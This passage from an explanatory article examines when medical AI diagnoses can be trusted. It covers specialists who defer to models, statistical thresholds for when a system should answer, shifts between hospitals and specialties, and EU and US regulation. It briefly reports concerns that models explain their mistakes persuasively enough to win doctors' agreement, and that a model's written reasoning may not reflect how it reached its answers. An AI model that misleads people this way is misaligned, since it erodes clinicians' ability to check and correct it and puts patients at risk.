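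This lowers the value of a review in the fever example, which assumed that the specialist was always right. Suppose instead that in half of cases the specialist follows the model's recommendation to treat, and in the other half finds the right answer. The average loss with a review is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.93 days, which is worse than the 0.68 days lost by treating no one. A review does better than treating no one only if the specialist follows the model blindly in fewer than about 30% of cases.

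A persuasive explanation could make this harder. McCoy told The Gateway that one of the team's biggest concerns was that models explain their mistakes in ways that make people agree with them. As a precaution, the doctor could record a judgment before seeing the model's. The model could also list the causes it considered and those it left out, so that the doctor has something specific to check.

Physicians can also help a model. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians' first-ranked diagnosis rose from 70.1% to 85.6% when Mehandru and colleagues gave it the physicians' explanation of each new piece of evidence. Adding the explanations from all earlier steps raised agreement to 88.1%. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient, but some nearly revealed the answer, for example by calling one diagnosis the least likely. The improvement therefore probably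 overstates how much a doctor's comments would help when the doctor is also unsure.

### Whether the process matters

There is a good argument that nobody needs to know how a model reasons if its answers are reliable enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and patients trust doctors without knowing what happens in their brains. In the hospital where unmentioned causes matter for 10% of the patients, about 97% of those for whom the model outputs 1 have the infection. That is a good reason to treat them, even if the model ignores other causes.

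Statistics can make this argument precise. Wang and colleagues use a method that chooses when a system should answer, based on its record on a set of test cases. They set a maximum error rate α and calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were that high:

P(at most E errors in n cases) = Σ from k = 0 to E of C(n, k) α^k (1 − α)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. If this probability is low enough, the system may answer. In the fever example, treating is cheaper than a review if fewer than 7.5% of the patients don't have the infection. A hospital could conclude this with 95% confidence after 39 cases without an error, or after 62 cases with one. Wang and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds however good or bad the system's confidence score is. A bad score only means that the system answers fewer questions.

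With the maximum error rate set to 15%, the system answered 55% of the questions on which its first eight answers agreed, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Answering all of these questions would also have met the limit, with 13.4% wrong. The system answered fewer largely because there were too few test cases to establish that answering more would keep errors within the limit. With more data from the same source, it could answer about 90%.

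The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. A threshold based on exam questions where 13.4% of unanimous answers are wrong gives no protection on a set where 79.0% are wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) found large differences in accuracy even between medical specialties. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly, but only 31% of those on speech and language pathology, where guessing would score 25%. All ten models in their main comparison did about as badly on that subject, so some of the questions may be faulty. The quality of the uncertainty estimates varied too. In pediatrics, the DeepSeek model was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but less well calibrated.

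The way people use a model can change just as much. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Critics replied that the test's exam-like format was unlike the way people talk to a chatbot. If they are right, results from this test, good or bad, may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

Knowing the process would help most when the model is used somewhere new. If it moves from the hospital where unmentioned causes matter for 10% of the patients to the one where they matter for half, the share of its confident answers that are right falls from 97% to 84%. Its record in the first hospital is not enough to predict this fall. Someone who knew that the model ignored unmentioned causes would expect it, and would know to check how common such causes are before using the model.

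Measuring the model's reliability again at the second hospital works for a fever if a laboratory test confirms the infection within days. It works badly for a disease that takes years to confirm, or when the first few errors could kill someone. It is also hard to find out how a model reaches its answers. Its written reasoning may not show this, and Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested whether it does by changing the reasoning. That study used multiple-choice questions.

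The most practical approach is to trust a model according to its measured reliability under tested conditions, and to test its assumptions before using it under others. Asking it about the same fever, first when the unmentioned causes are rare and then when they are common, would reveal the weakness in the example without looking inside the network. This only works for changes that the testers think of, so a model in a new setting should start with cases where a mistake does little harm and the outcome is soon known.

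The law requires measured performance and human oversight, but not proof of how a system reasons. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, including those for emergency patient triage and many medical devices, to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions and design the systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as triage, and from August 2, 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so the dates may have changed. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software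 that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which is difficult if the model's explanation doesn't reflect how it reached them.
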